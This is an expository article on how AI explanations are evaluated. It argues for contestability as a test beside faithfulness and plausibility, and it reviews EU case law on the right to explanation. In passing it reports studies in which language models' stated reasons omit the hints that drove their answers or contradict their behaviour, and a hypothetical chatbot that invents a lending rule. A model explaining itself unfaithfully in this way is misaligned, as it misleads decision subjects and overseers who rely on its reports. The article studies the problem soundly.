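# Contestability as a test of AI explanations

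## What AI explanations are and how they are usually judged

An AI explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. People want explanations because they cannot find the reasons by inspecting the model itself. A refusal of credit, for example, may be computed from millions of numerical parameters, none of which is recognizable as a reason. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to supply reasons in a form people can use.

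Researchers have proposed many ways to evaluate AI explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications with metrics for explanations and sorted them into 41 groups. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a research seminar, records a count of nearly 250 proposed properties and a complaint that many studies never test their explanations on people. Most of the debate is about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Simulatability, which is closely related to faithfulness, is how well an explanation lets a reader predict what the model will do on other inputs. Contestability is a further test, of how far an explanation gives someone usable grounds for challenging a wrong decision without prompting challenges to right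 ones.

### The kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how far it pushed the output one way or the other. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME. It makes many altered copies of a single input, such as a text with some words deleted, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. LIME finds the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g). The first term measures how badly g imitates the full model f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the input x, and the second penalises complexity in g. For a model that diagnoses flu, the result might be a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

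A sufficient-condition rule has the form "if this holds, the output stays the same, whatever else changes". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) call such rules anchors. A rule qualifies if the model gives the same output on at least a set share of the altered inputs that satisfy it, 95 percent in their examples. In a model that labels film reviews, the words "not" and "bad" together anchor the label "positive". In a model that predicts loan defaults, a credit score of 649 or less anchors the label "bad loan".

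A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to come out the other way. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), you are told that the lender refused you a loan because your income was £30,000, and that you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. You can produce such an explanation without looking inside the model. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

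The remaining two kinds are prose written by language models, the systems behind chatbots. A written rationale comes after the answer. For example, when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A chain of thought comes before the answer. A model deciding whether a monkey would outlive a human being might write that monkeys live about 20 years and people about 80, and then answer no. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives both examples. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds as guides to a model's behaviour. They had expected chains of thought to be better, because an answer can depend on text that precedes it but not on text that follows.

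### Testing for faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined faithfulness and plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and later work repeats their definitions. They also explain why faithfulness is hard to measure. Researchers cannot ask people whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Every test therefore relies on a proxy for faithfulness.

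If the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, researchers count how often its outputs match the original's. For attributions, the usual proxy is erasure, which means deleting the words the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Sometimes researchers can set up an experiment so that they know which features matter to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, and it recovered more than 90 percent of the important features.

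Researchers test chains of thought by adding a misleading hint to a question, selecting the cases where the hint influenced the answer, and checking whether the model's text mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 such cases from reasoning models, which write "thinking" text before the answer that the user sees. The thinking text mentioned the hint in 87.9 percent of cases, while the visible answer mentioned it in 32.9 percent. Whether a run passes this test can therefore depend on which text the reader sees. These percentages come from keyword matching. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar gap and treats keyword rates as a guide only to its direction and rough size.

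Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, think that many of these stand-ins for faithfulness fail for language models. The same prompt can yield different answers on different runs, and deleting a comma can change an answer. Erasure has its own problem, since a model may still predict a review's sentiment after the experimenter has removed every word that carries sentiment. Herrewijnen and colleagues grant that if an explanation credits certain words and the output survives their removal, the explanation may have been unfaithful and the test may have correctly shown this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the stand-ins rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

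Jacovi and Goldberg had already abandoned a strict yes-or-no test of faithfulness. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the two diverge. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

### Testing for plausibility

Plausibility is easier to measure. Some researchers ask people to rate explanations. Others ask people to mark the words or image regions that justify an answer, then compute how much these overlap with what the explanation highlights. The second method takes little work once the marked data exist, which partly explains its popularity. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods. In that review, 68 of the 181 papers that ran a quantitative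 evaluation used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria.

The score depends on who judges the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. On matters where people reasonably disagree, such as what counts as hate speech, a good explanation also scores lower if it differs from the one person's explanation used for comparison.

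### Testing for simulatability

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer yes for penguins too. Chen and colleagues tested such expectations by generating related questions, having people infer the model's answers from its explanation, and counting how often they were right. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, people were right about 80 percent of the time on yes/no questions, where guessing would be right half the time.

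A high figure may only mean that the model was easy to predict anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by having other language models predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict 70 percent of a model's decisions correctly unaided and 79 percent with the explanation, the explanation has removed three tenths of their errors (0.09 / 0.30), a gain of 0.3. Mayne and colleagues present this measure as a test of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful account of how a model decides should help people predict its decisions. They tested 18 models on records of patients, employees and the like, changing one or two features at a time, and the models scored between 11 and 37 percent. Between 5 and 15 percent of the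 explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

Using language models as the readers saves money but creates new problems. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave some of these readers only the task and the names of the possible classes, with no explanation. They still matched the model's answers more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets, mostly, it seems, by solving the task themselves. When the experimenters replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", a dummy explanation that only revealed the hidden name beat every real explanation method.

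How much an explanation helps also depends on how capable the reader is. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and language models as readers. Explanations helped both, but the weaker of the two language models gained roughly 30 points of accuracy and the stronger about 15. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks at odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, which are closer to what a person checking for errors faces than a table of patient data is. Explanations from two ordinary models did not help any of the five readers tested. After the experimenters trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the models now made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

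### Where the tests disagree

A full printout of a model's parameters is a perfectly faithful account of what the model computes. But it persuades nobody, and as Chen and colleagues point out, no human reader could predict anything from it.

In one of the LIME experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students 10 predictions, 8 of them right, and 10 of the students said they would trust the classifier. Then the students saw which parts of each picture had driven the prediction. The explanations were faithful to the classifier, but they showed it relying on snow, which is an absurd reason to call an animal a wolf. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell to 3, and the number who suspected that snow played a part rose from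 12 to 25.

The reverse also happens. GPT-4's account of the Casablanca sandwich is sensible and factually sound, and anyone who believed it would expect the model to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but its answer was the opposite. Mayne and colleagues found a starker contradiction in the later GPT-5.2. They gave it a driving dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle against active intervention, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

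Across many questions, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.012 between how plausible people rated an explanation and how well it let them predict the model's behavior. Noisy ratings cannot account for this, since raters agreed with one another about plausibility far more closely, at 0.388.

Such results are one reason to distrust plausibility as a goal, and *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* makes the fullest case against it. An explanation is supposed to show how the model decided, and models do not decide as people do, so explanations should not be judged by how well they match human reasons. If someone had tuned the wolf explanations to match what people would mark, the highlight would have moved from the snow to the animal, hiding the model's reliance on the snow.

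The paper's second argument concerns convincing explanations of wrong outputs, which it calls misleading explanations. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time and a person working alone is right 70 percent of the time. The person accepts the AI's answer whenever the explanation is convincing, but the explanations are just as convincing when the AI is wrong. Whether the person accepts an answer is then unrelated to whether it is right, so the pair will be right between 70 and 80 percent of the time. The paper proves that if plausibility is independent of correctness, a person and an AI together can never outperform the better of the two. To outperform both, the person must accept right answers more often than wrong ones, so plausibility helps only to the extent that it correlates with correctness. Jacovi and Goldberg had illustrated the danger with what they thought might be the worst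 case, in which a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it.

People understand familiar reasons more easily, as defenders of plausibility point out, but they can also understand unfamiliar ones. If a caption on a heatmap says that the model identified a bee by the flower beneath it, readers can understand the reason and easily see that it is a bad one. Still, as Dembinsky and colleagues note, a person looking at a strange explanation cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

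### A refused loan

A small example makes it possible to compare explanations by hand. A lender scores applicants with this formula, with money in thousands of euros:

score = 0.02 × income + 0.03 × (−debt) + 0.05 × years in job

The lender approves anyone who scores 0.40 or more. One applicant has an income of 30 and has spent 2 years in her job, and the lender has recorded her debt as 12. Her score is 0.60 − 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.34, so the lender refuses her. But her debt is really 7, which would give her a score of 0.60 − 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.49 and a loan.

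The lender could explain the refusal in several ways. An attribution would list +0.60 for income, −0.36 for debt and +0.10 for time in the job. A rule might be that the lender refuses everyone with an income of 30 or less, a debt of 12 or more and at most 2 years in the job. A counterfactual might be that she would have got the loan with an income of 33. A written rationale might be that her debts are too high for what she earns. Each is true to the formula and the recorded figures, and none would seem odd to a loan officer. Which of them would let her, or someone helping her, discover the mistake?

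## Contestability as a third test beside faithfulness and plausibility

Of the four explanations of the refused loan, only the rule would let the applicant find the mistake on her own. It lists a debt of 12 or more as one of the conditions for refusal, and she knows that she owes 7. Her real record would have got her the loan, so any rule that guarantees refusal must include a condition that her real record does not meet. Anchors that hold in only 95 percent of cases lack that guarantee. The attribution also contains the error, since −0.36 is what a debt of 12 contributes to the score, but she would need the formula to work that out.

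### A narrow definition

People use the word "contestability" loosely. In 2019 the Australian government proposed it as a principle of AI ethics and asked for comments. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 of the replies and found that respondents agreed that contestability protects individuals but did not agree on what it is.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability narrowly as providing information that a decision subject, the person a decision is about, can use as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke the decision. They use "revoke" to also cover reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again.

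Contestability in this sense is about changing a past decision. Recourse is advice on what the applicant can change to get a better decision next time, based on the assumption that the refusal was correct. A lender gives her recourse by telling her to raise her income to 33, and grounds to contest by telling her that it recorded her debt as 12.

The definition also concerns a single decision. Whether a lender should use a model depends on how the model performs across all applicants, and the lender and its experts have to show that it performs well. But a model that is right 95 percent of the time can still be wrong about an applicant, and then she has to find the error.

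Huang and Grote assume that the two sides, such as a lender and a loan applicant, have opposed interests. If the applicant finds an error, the lender may lose trust or money, so it has some reason to hide the error. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) had already distinguished such settings from cooperative ones, such as a company building a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. The company and the doctors both want the most helpful explanation, whereas a lender would prefer one that is hard to dispute.

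The definition uses the term "information", which is broader than "explanation". A note that the model's prediction for this applicant was uncertain would count, although it explains nothing. The information also doesn't have to be about the model's internal workings, since an error may come from elsewhere, as it does here.

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how good the information must be. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the overturning standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. A bank statement showing a debt of 7 meets the triggering standard, but to meet the overturning standard, someone has to put the 7 into the formula and get 0.49.

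Huang and Grote ask only that information meet the triggering standard. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask for evidence that should, by the decision-maker's own principles, lead it to reverse the decision. They argue that LIME, anchors and counterfactuals do not provide such evidence. An explanation that doesn't meet their standard may still be enough to get a case reopened.

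### Wider definitions

Other researchers treat contestability as a property of a whole system. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) call an AI system contestable if people can intervene in it throughout its life, from the first design choices to the period after a decision. They reviewed the literature and identified five features of such systems and six practices for developing them. Explanations are only one of the features. The others are safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive controls, a way to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. The practices range from assessing likely harms before development to oversight by third parties.

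Alfrink and colleagues also say that the explanation should cover both why the decision is a good one and how the system reached it, and that the decision subject should be able to argue with a person who has the power to change the outcome. Huang and Grote object that this account includes questions about whether anyone should use the model at all, which call for different information. The narrow definition is easier to use when judging a single explanation, but it assumes that someone at the lender will read the applicant's letter.

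*The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) starts from what a patient might want to dispute: the use of personal data, possible bias, the system's performance, and the division of work between the system and the medical staff. From these it derives thirteen pieces of information that a hospital should be able to provide if a patient contests a diagnosis. These include where the data came from, who labelled the training data, which alternative diagnoses the system considered and how probable it rated them, and who is legally responsible.

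Few of the thirteen describe how the system arrived at this diagnosis. Ploug and Holm regard that as an advantage, because a hospital can meet the requirements even with a model too complex for anyone to follow step by step. Facts about data sources could also help the loan applicant. If she learned that the debt figure came from a credit bureau, she could ask the bureau what it has on file. But Ploug and Holm suspect that lending and law need stricter requirements than medicine, because the parties' interests conflict more.

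### Advisers, auditors and AI critics

Huang and Grote have a lay critic in mind, though they allow her expert help. More generally, a critic is anyone, human or AI, who checks a decision and may object to it. The same explanation can be useless to one critic and decisive for another.

An adviser who has seen the lender's formula can divide 0.36 by 0.03 and get the recorded debt of 12. The adviser does not know that this figure is wrong, and the applicant could not have worked it out from the attribution, but together they can find the error. Decision subjects seem to want this kind of help. In the 2025 study *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, they asked for cooperation in making sense of decisions and support in contesting them.

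Bordt and colleagues consider an external examiner who investigates on the decision subject's behalf. Such an auditor may have access to the model and to thousands of decisions, and can notice that the lender refuses people from one district unusually often, which no single applicant could see. But the auditor is worse placed than this applicant to find an error in her file. The record has 12, the calculation uses 12, and the arithmetic is right, so the auditor will find nothing to object to without comparing the record with an outside source.

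The critic may also be another AI system. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) allows for automated systems that contest one another's decisions, and Alfrink and colleagues describe a second system that checks every decision and passes disagreements to a person. An AI critic can read explanations far too long for an applicant, and do so for every file, so brevity and plain language matter less. But like the auditor, an AI critic that works from the same credit record as the lender's model will find the refusal correct.

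### Four cases

A few variations on the loan example show how the tests come apart.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant only that she would have got the loan with an income of 33. That is true to the formula, so it would do well on a test of faithfulness. But she would then seek a raise she does not need, because with her real debt she would qualify on an income of 25.5.

Suppose instead that the lender writes that her debts are too high for what she earns. This is the most convincing of the explanations, because lenders refuse people for that reason every day. But the decision is wrong, and because the explanation contains no figure, she can't check it against her own papers and may simply believe it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people flawed chains of reasoning and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's output. Of the types of flaw tested,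 omissions were the hardest to detect.

Suppose the lender now breaks the debt down into 7 for a student loan and 5 for a tractor, but the applicant is a dental nurse who lives in a flat. If a researcher asked her to rate how plausible this was as a reason for refusing her a loan, she would rate it very low. Yet it exposes the error better than anything else the lender could send, because it identifies the entry she has to dispute. The explanation looks absurd because something has gone wrong in the decision it explains, as with the wolves and the snow.

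In the last case the explanation is false. A chatbot that the lender uses for customer letters writes that the lender never lends to anyone who owes more than 11. No such limit exists. The same applicant would score 0.54 and get the loan if she had a debt of 12 and an income of 40. But she infers from the letter that the lender thinks she owes more than 11, so she writes back with proof that she owes 7, and a clerk reopens the file.

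The false explanation in the letter met the triggering standard, because it got her a hearing. It cannot meet the overturning standard, because it does not reliably predict what the lender will do once it has the right figure. If she had really owed 11, she would have been within the limit in the letter, but her score would have been 0.37 and the lender would have refused her again. With a debt of 7 she wins, but she wins because of the formula and the bank statement, not the letter.

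### A faithfulness score that misses the errors

Invented cases can show only that the tests may disagree. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured a related gap in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They studied circuits, small parts of a neural network that researchers propose as an account of how the whole network does a task. To check a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the network, usually by replacing its activity with averages or with activity from another input, and see whether the circuit still behaves like the full model.

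The main task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a bone to", where the right answer is Ann. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, gave the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would therefore match the model's answer on more than 99 percent of the prompts but account for none of its errors.

The best-known circuit for this task, which researchers had worked out by hand, comes close to that. Its faithfulness score was 0.956, where 1 means that the right name beats the wrong one by the same average margin in the circuit as in the full model. The circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. Three circuits found by automated methods showed the same pattern. Across all four, agreement with the model ranged from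 97.3 to 99.5 percent on right answers and from 11.4 to 41.7 percent on errors.

These figures come from tests that replaced activity in the rest of the network with averages. When Zhang and colleagues used activity from other prompts instead, the handmade circuit reproduced 40.6 percent of the errors, but its agreement on right answers fell to 91.2 percent. The rarity of errors only partly explains the gap. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, 38 percent of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet one small circuit matched 80.3 percent of the right answers and 54.4 percent of the wrong ones. Some of the gaps on science questions shrank when errors were compared with right answers that had been equally close calls, but all the gaps on the name task persisted. Among the exceptions was a circuit for a model that completes the documentation of computer code, which reproduced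 69.4 percent of errors and 65.6 percent of right answers.

Zhang and colleagues recovered many of the missing errors by adding 63 components to the handmade circuit, each an attention head (a part that moves information between words) at one position in the sentence. On fresh prompts, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on right answers fell by less than half a point. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the circuit chose the right name when the researchers replaced the information the added heads took from the object word with what those heads would have taken from "snack". A critic could object that who received the gift should not depend on whether it was a bone or a snack.

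Most faithfulness scores are averages over many inputs, so for a fairly accurate model they mainly reflect how well the explanation accounts for right answers, whereas critics need it to account for the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting scores for right and wrong answers separately, which would be an easy improvement. They treat reproducing errors as necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. Pushing the circuit's output towards the repeated name, for instance, reproduced at least as many errors as one of their more careful remedies. Similarly, a perfect copy of the lender's formula would reproduce the wrongful refusal exactly, without showing that the debt of 12 was false.

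### The argument for a third test

The case for testing contestability separately begins with the widely accepted premise that AI systems make wrong decisions that their operators fail to catch.

The next premise is that some of those errors will be found only if someone else objects. This is clearest when the critic knows something the operator does not, such as how much she actually owes. The premise is weaker in cooperative settings, where developers look for errors themselves and have good reason to find them.

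An objection also needs grounds. Ploug and Holm call the bare right to say "I disagree" empty, because nothing obliges a decision-maker to take the disagreement into account. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) says a decision subject needs information to understand the decision, to decide whether to contest it, and to have grounds if she does. It adds that research on explainable AI had not yet aimed to produce explanations for this purpose.

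A further premise is that critics get their grounds from explanations. This is the easiest premise to attack, because critics could often get those grounds more simply. Huang and Grote point out that a bank worried about wrong records can ask applicants to confirm what it has on file. That is a good reason to send people their files, but a copy of the file would not help against a model that has learned a bad pattern from good data. Where the file does work better than the explanation, one would find that out by testing for contestability.

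The last premise is that an explanation's faithfulness and plausibility scores do not show how much it helps a critic. The loan cases show that the scores can fail in this way, and the circuits suggest that they do, but neither shows how often this happens with the explanations people receive.

If all this is right, anyone who gives explanations so that people can correct wrong decisions should test whether the explanations help them do so, because explanations can score well on faithfulness and plausibility and still fail at this. This does not apply to every use of explanations. A scientist who wants to know what a model has learned, for example, has good reason to care about faithfulness first.

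### Objections

One could object that contestability is the same test as faithfulness. Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is true, and they warn that a false one may make the decision impossible to contest. A complete and truthful explanation of the refusal would also include the recorded debt of 12, so perhaps the applicant's only problem is that the lender left something out.

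But every readable explanation leaves something out, and an explanation can score better on faithfulness by leaving out the wrong thing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example based on the notices that American lenders send to applicants they refuse. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo splits the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons will list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the figure for credit use alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender has that figure wrong,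 the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues think faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because an explanation can be accurate about several different things, and which of them matters depends on the explanation's purpose. A defender of faithfulness could therefore choose a version that ranks reasons by how much correcting each one would help. But if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking gives neither any weight. The defender also gives up the objection by using the aim of finding errors to choose among faithful explanations. And the fact that she owes 7 lies outside the model, so no definition of faithfulness to the model covers it. Still, faithfulness matters more the further a challenge goes, as the chatbot's letter showed.

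In an adversarial setting, the lender can also choose among explanations. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same prediction by the same model. One method ranked the first input as a strong influence, while another ranked the ninth highest. The researchers doubt that a complex model has a single true reason for a decision. If they are right, a lender required to give a faithful explanation can still choose the one that is hardest to dispute.

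A more practical difficulty is that the test seems to need a list of wrong decisions, which often nobody has. If a lender turns someone down, nobody learns whether she would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues help by separating two kinds of error. A decision is normatively incorrect if it is wrong about what the decision-maker cares about, in this case whether she would repay. It is epistemically incorrect if it differs from what her true features warrant. In their notation, the lender should approve when p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the real probability that someone with features x will repay and τ is the threshold the lender has set for acceptable risk. In practice the lender has only an estimate of p and a recorded version of x, and either can be wrong.

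If the formula is sound, the refusal was epistemically incorrect whatever the applicant would have done with the money. Experimenters can create errors of this kind by altering figures in some records, then test whether critics who get an explanation find them. Only the experimenters need to know which figures were altered. But critics who find planted errors may still miss the kinds that nobody thought to plant. A complaint that the threshold itself is unfair also has no known correct answer to check against, and Freiesleben and colleagues set such disputes aside.

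The test might also reward explanations that provoke challenges to correct decisions. An explanation that made every refusal look suspicious would help people find all the wrong refusals, but it would also lead them to challenge the correct ones. Errors in an explanation can lead people to reject a correct answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined models that first detect features a person can name and then compute a label from them. When the label was correct, each wrongly detected feature reduced the odds that a participant would classify the case correctly by 28%. The effect almost disappeared when participants could correct the features. The analysis was exploratory, and no case had more than two wrongly detected features.

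A test of contestability must penalize an explanation for prompting challenges to correct decisions. Suppose 10 of 100 loan refusals are wrong. An explanation that leads all 100 applicants to appeal will catch the 10 errors, but so would a line in the letter inviting everyone to appeal. An explanation that leads to 12 appeals, 8 of them justified, misses two errors but shows far more clearly where the errors are. How to weigh missed errors against wasted reviews depends on the stakes and on the standard of evidence. A mistaken challenge may take a clerk an hour to review, while overturning a correct refusal could leave someone with a loan she cannot repay.

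Contestability may not be a property of the explanation at all, since so much depends on who reads the explanation and what happens to the complaint. Lyons and colleagues hold that it requires ways to lodge a challenge and processes for reviewing it, in addition to any explanation. They cite a survey of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against the removal of content; many had trouble doing so, and some platforms had no appeal process. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can contest an input to a decision if it was never recorded, but that a good record does not create a procedure for contesting the input. For this reason, some researchers prefer to rate whole systems, as *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) does with a scale of more than twenty weighted criteria.

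Despite this, explanations can still be compared. Plausibility and simulatability also depend on the reader. An evaluator can keep the reader and the appeal process fixed, change only the explanation, and count how many wrong decisions are discovered. The result holds for that kind of reader and that process. A lender testing whether its refusal letters expose errors should therefore try them on applicants who have their own bank statements in front of them, rather than on loan officers, who know more about lending but don't know what the applicant owes.

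## What the law requires an explanation to make possible

No European law requires lenders to test their letters this way. But when a computer refuses someone a loan, that person has a legal right to contest the decision. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the main purpose of explaining such decisions to people is to let them use that right.

### The right to contest

The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in force since 2018. Article 22 bans organisations from making a decision about someone solely by automated means if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must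 at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" excludes many decisions. For example, Article 22(3) does not apply if a loan officer weighs a model's output against other evidence and then refuses the applicant. The provision also does not set out a procedure for contesting a decision or a standard for judging the challenge.

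Under Article 15, anyone may ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions an explanation. That word appears in Recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law but are not binding on their own. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a typical case, and lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have.

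### The dispute over a right to explanation

Lawyers have disagreed since before the GDPR took effect about whether it gives people a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it does not. Recital 71 is not binding, and the legislators left explanation out of Article 22(3), although an earlier draft from the European Parliament included it. The phrase "the logic involved" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what organisations must tell people around the time they collect their data. There is no decision to explain at that point, so on this reading the phrase can only mean a general description of the system.

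Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it and is enough for her to exercise her other rights. In their view, the right to contest implies a right to explanation, because someone who does not know the reasons for a decision cannot say what is wrong with them. Without an explanation, the loan applicant could still demand a human review and enclose her bank statement, but she would have no particular reason to think the statement mattered.

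### When a credit score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, which makes it unclear who owes the applicant an answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose her data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the decisions.

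If SCHUFA had been right about that, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender would not have known how the agency calculated the score. The CJEU regarded this as a gap in legal protection and closed it by reading "decision" broadly. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is too low.

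Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, pointed out that the CJEU relied on that finding. It was more obvious that a score was automated than that it was a decision. An agency whose customers often overrule its scores could therefore still argue that Article 22 does not apply to it. Where the article does apply, the SCHUFA ruling also gives people the right to challenge decisions authorised by national law, a kind of decision that Article 22(3) does not mention.

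### What an explanation must let a person do

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this inadequate in 2019. The agency supplied nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, and CK sued again.

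The Vienna court that heard the new case noticed that the information CK had received showed her to have very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite. The court appointed an expert, who thought that the agency should give CK her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

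The CJEU reasoned that people have a right to information about automated decisions mainly so that they can give their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued, although the court placed the right in Article 15, so a person has to ask for the explanation.

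An organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise or easy to understand. The complexity of a system does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The CJEU suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why the score it had sent CK differed from the one that had counted against her.

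The lender's three-part formula in the loan example is simple enough that a judge might accept it. With a real scoring model, however, the CJEU's ruling favours applicants without an expert adviser over those who have one, because it did not require organisations to disclose the full algorithm, which an adviser could have used to trace a wrong entry.

Organisations often cite trade secrets when they refuse to explain a decision, as both agencies did. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's data, must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. She should still learn something. But the official who reviews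 the material, like any outside auditor, would not know what she actually owes, so an error could go unnoticed.

### How close this comes to a test of contestability

The CJEU made contesting a decision the purpose of an explanation, but did not make it the test of whether an explanation is adequate. The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if it lets the person challenge the decision "in a real, profound and promising way". The CJEU did not repeat those words. Its formal ruling requires an account of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. A judge applying the ruling will ask whether the account is faithful to how the decision was made and whether an ordinary person can comprehend it. A person can comprehend an explanation without noticing that the decision was wrong.

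In the refused loan example, the counterfactual about an income of 33 hid the mistake from the applicant, yet it is the kind of statement the CJEU thought might be enough. But the lender must also make clear that it used her debt, and she has a separate right to see the data it holds, where she will find the 12. The CJEU assigned the checking of personal data to this general right of access, not to the explanation. Together the two rights would expose the mistake in her file. If the flaw were in the model itself, she would depend on the explanation, which nobody has to test for whether it can reveal errors.

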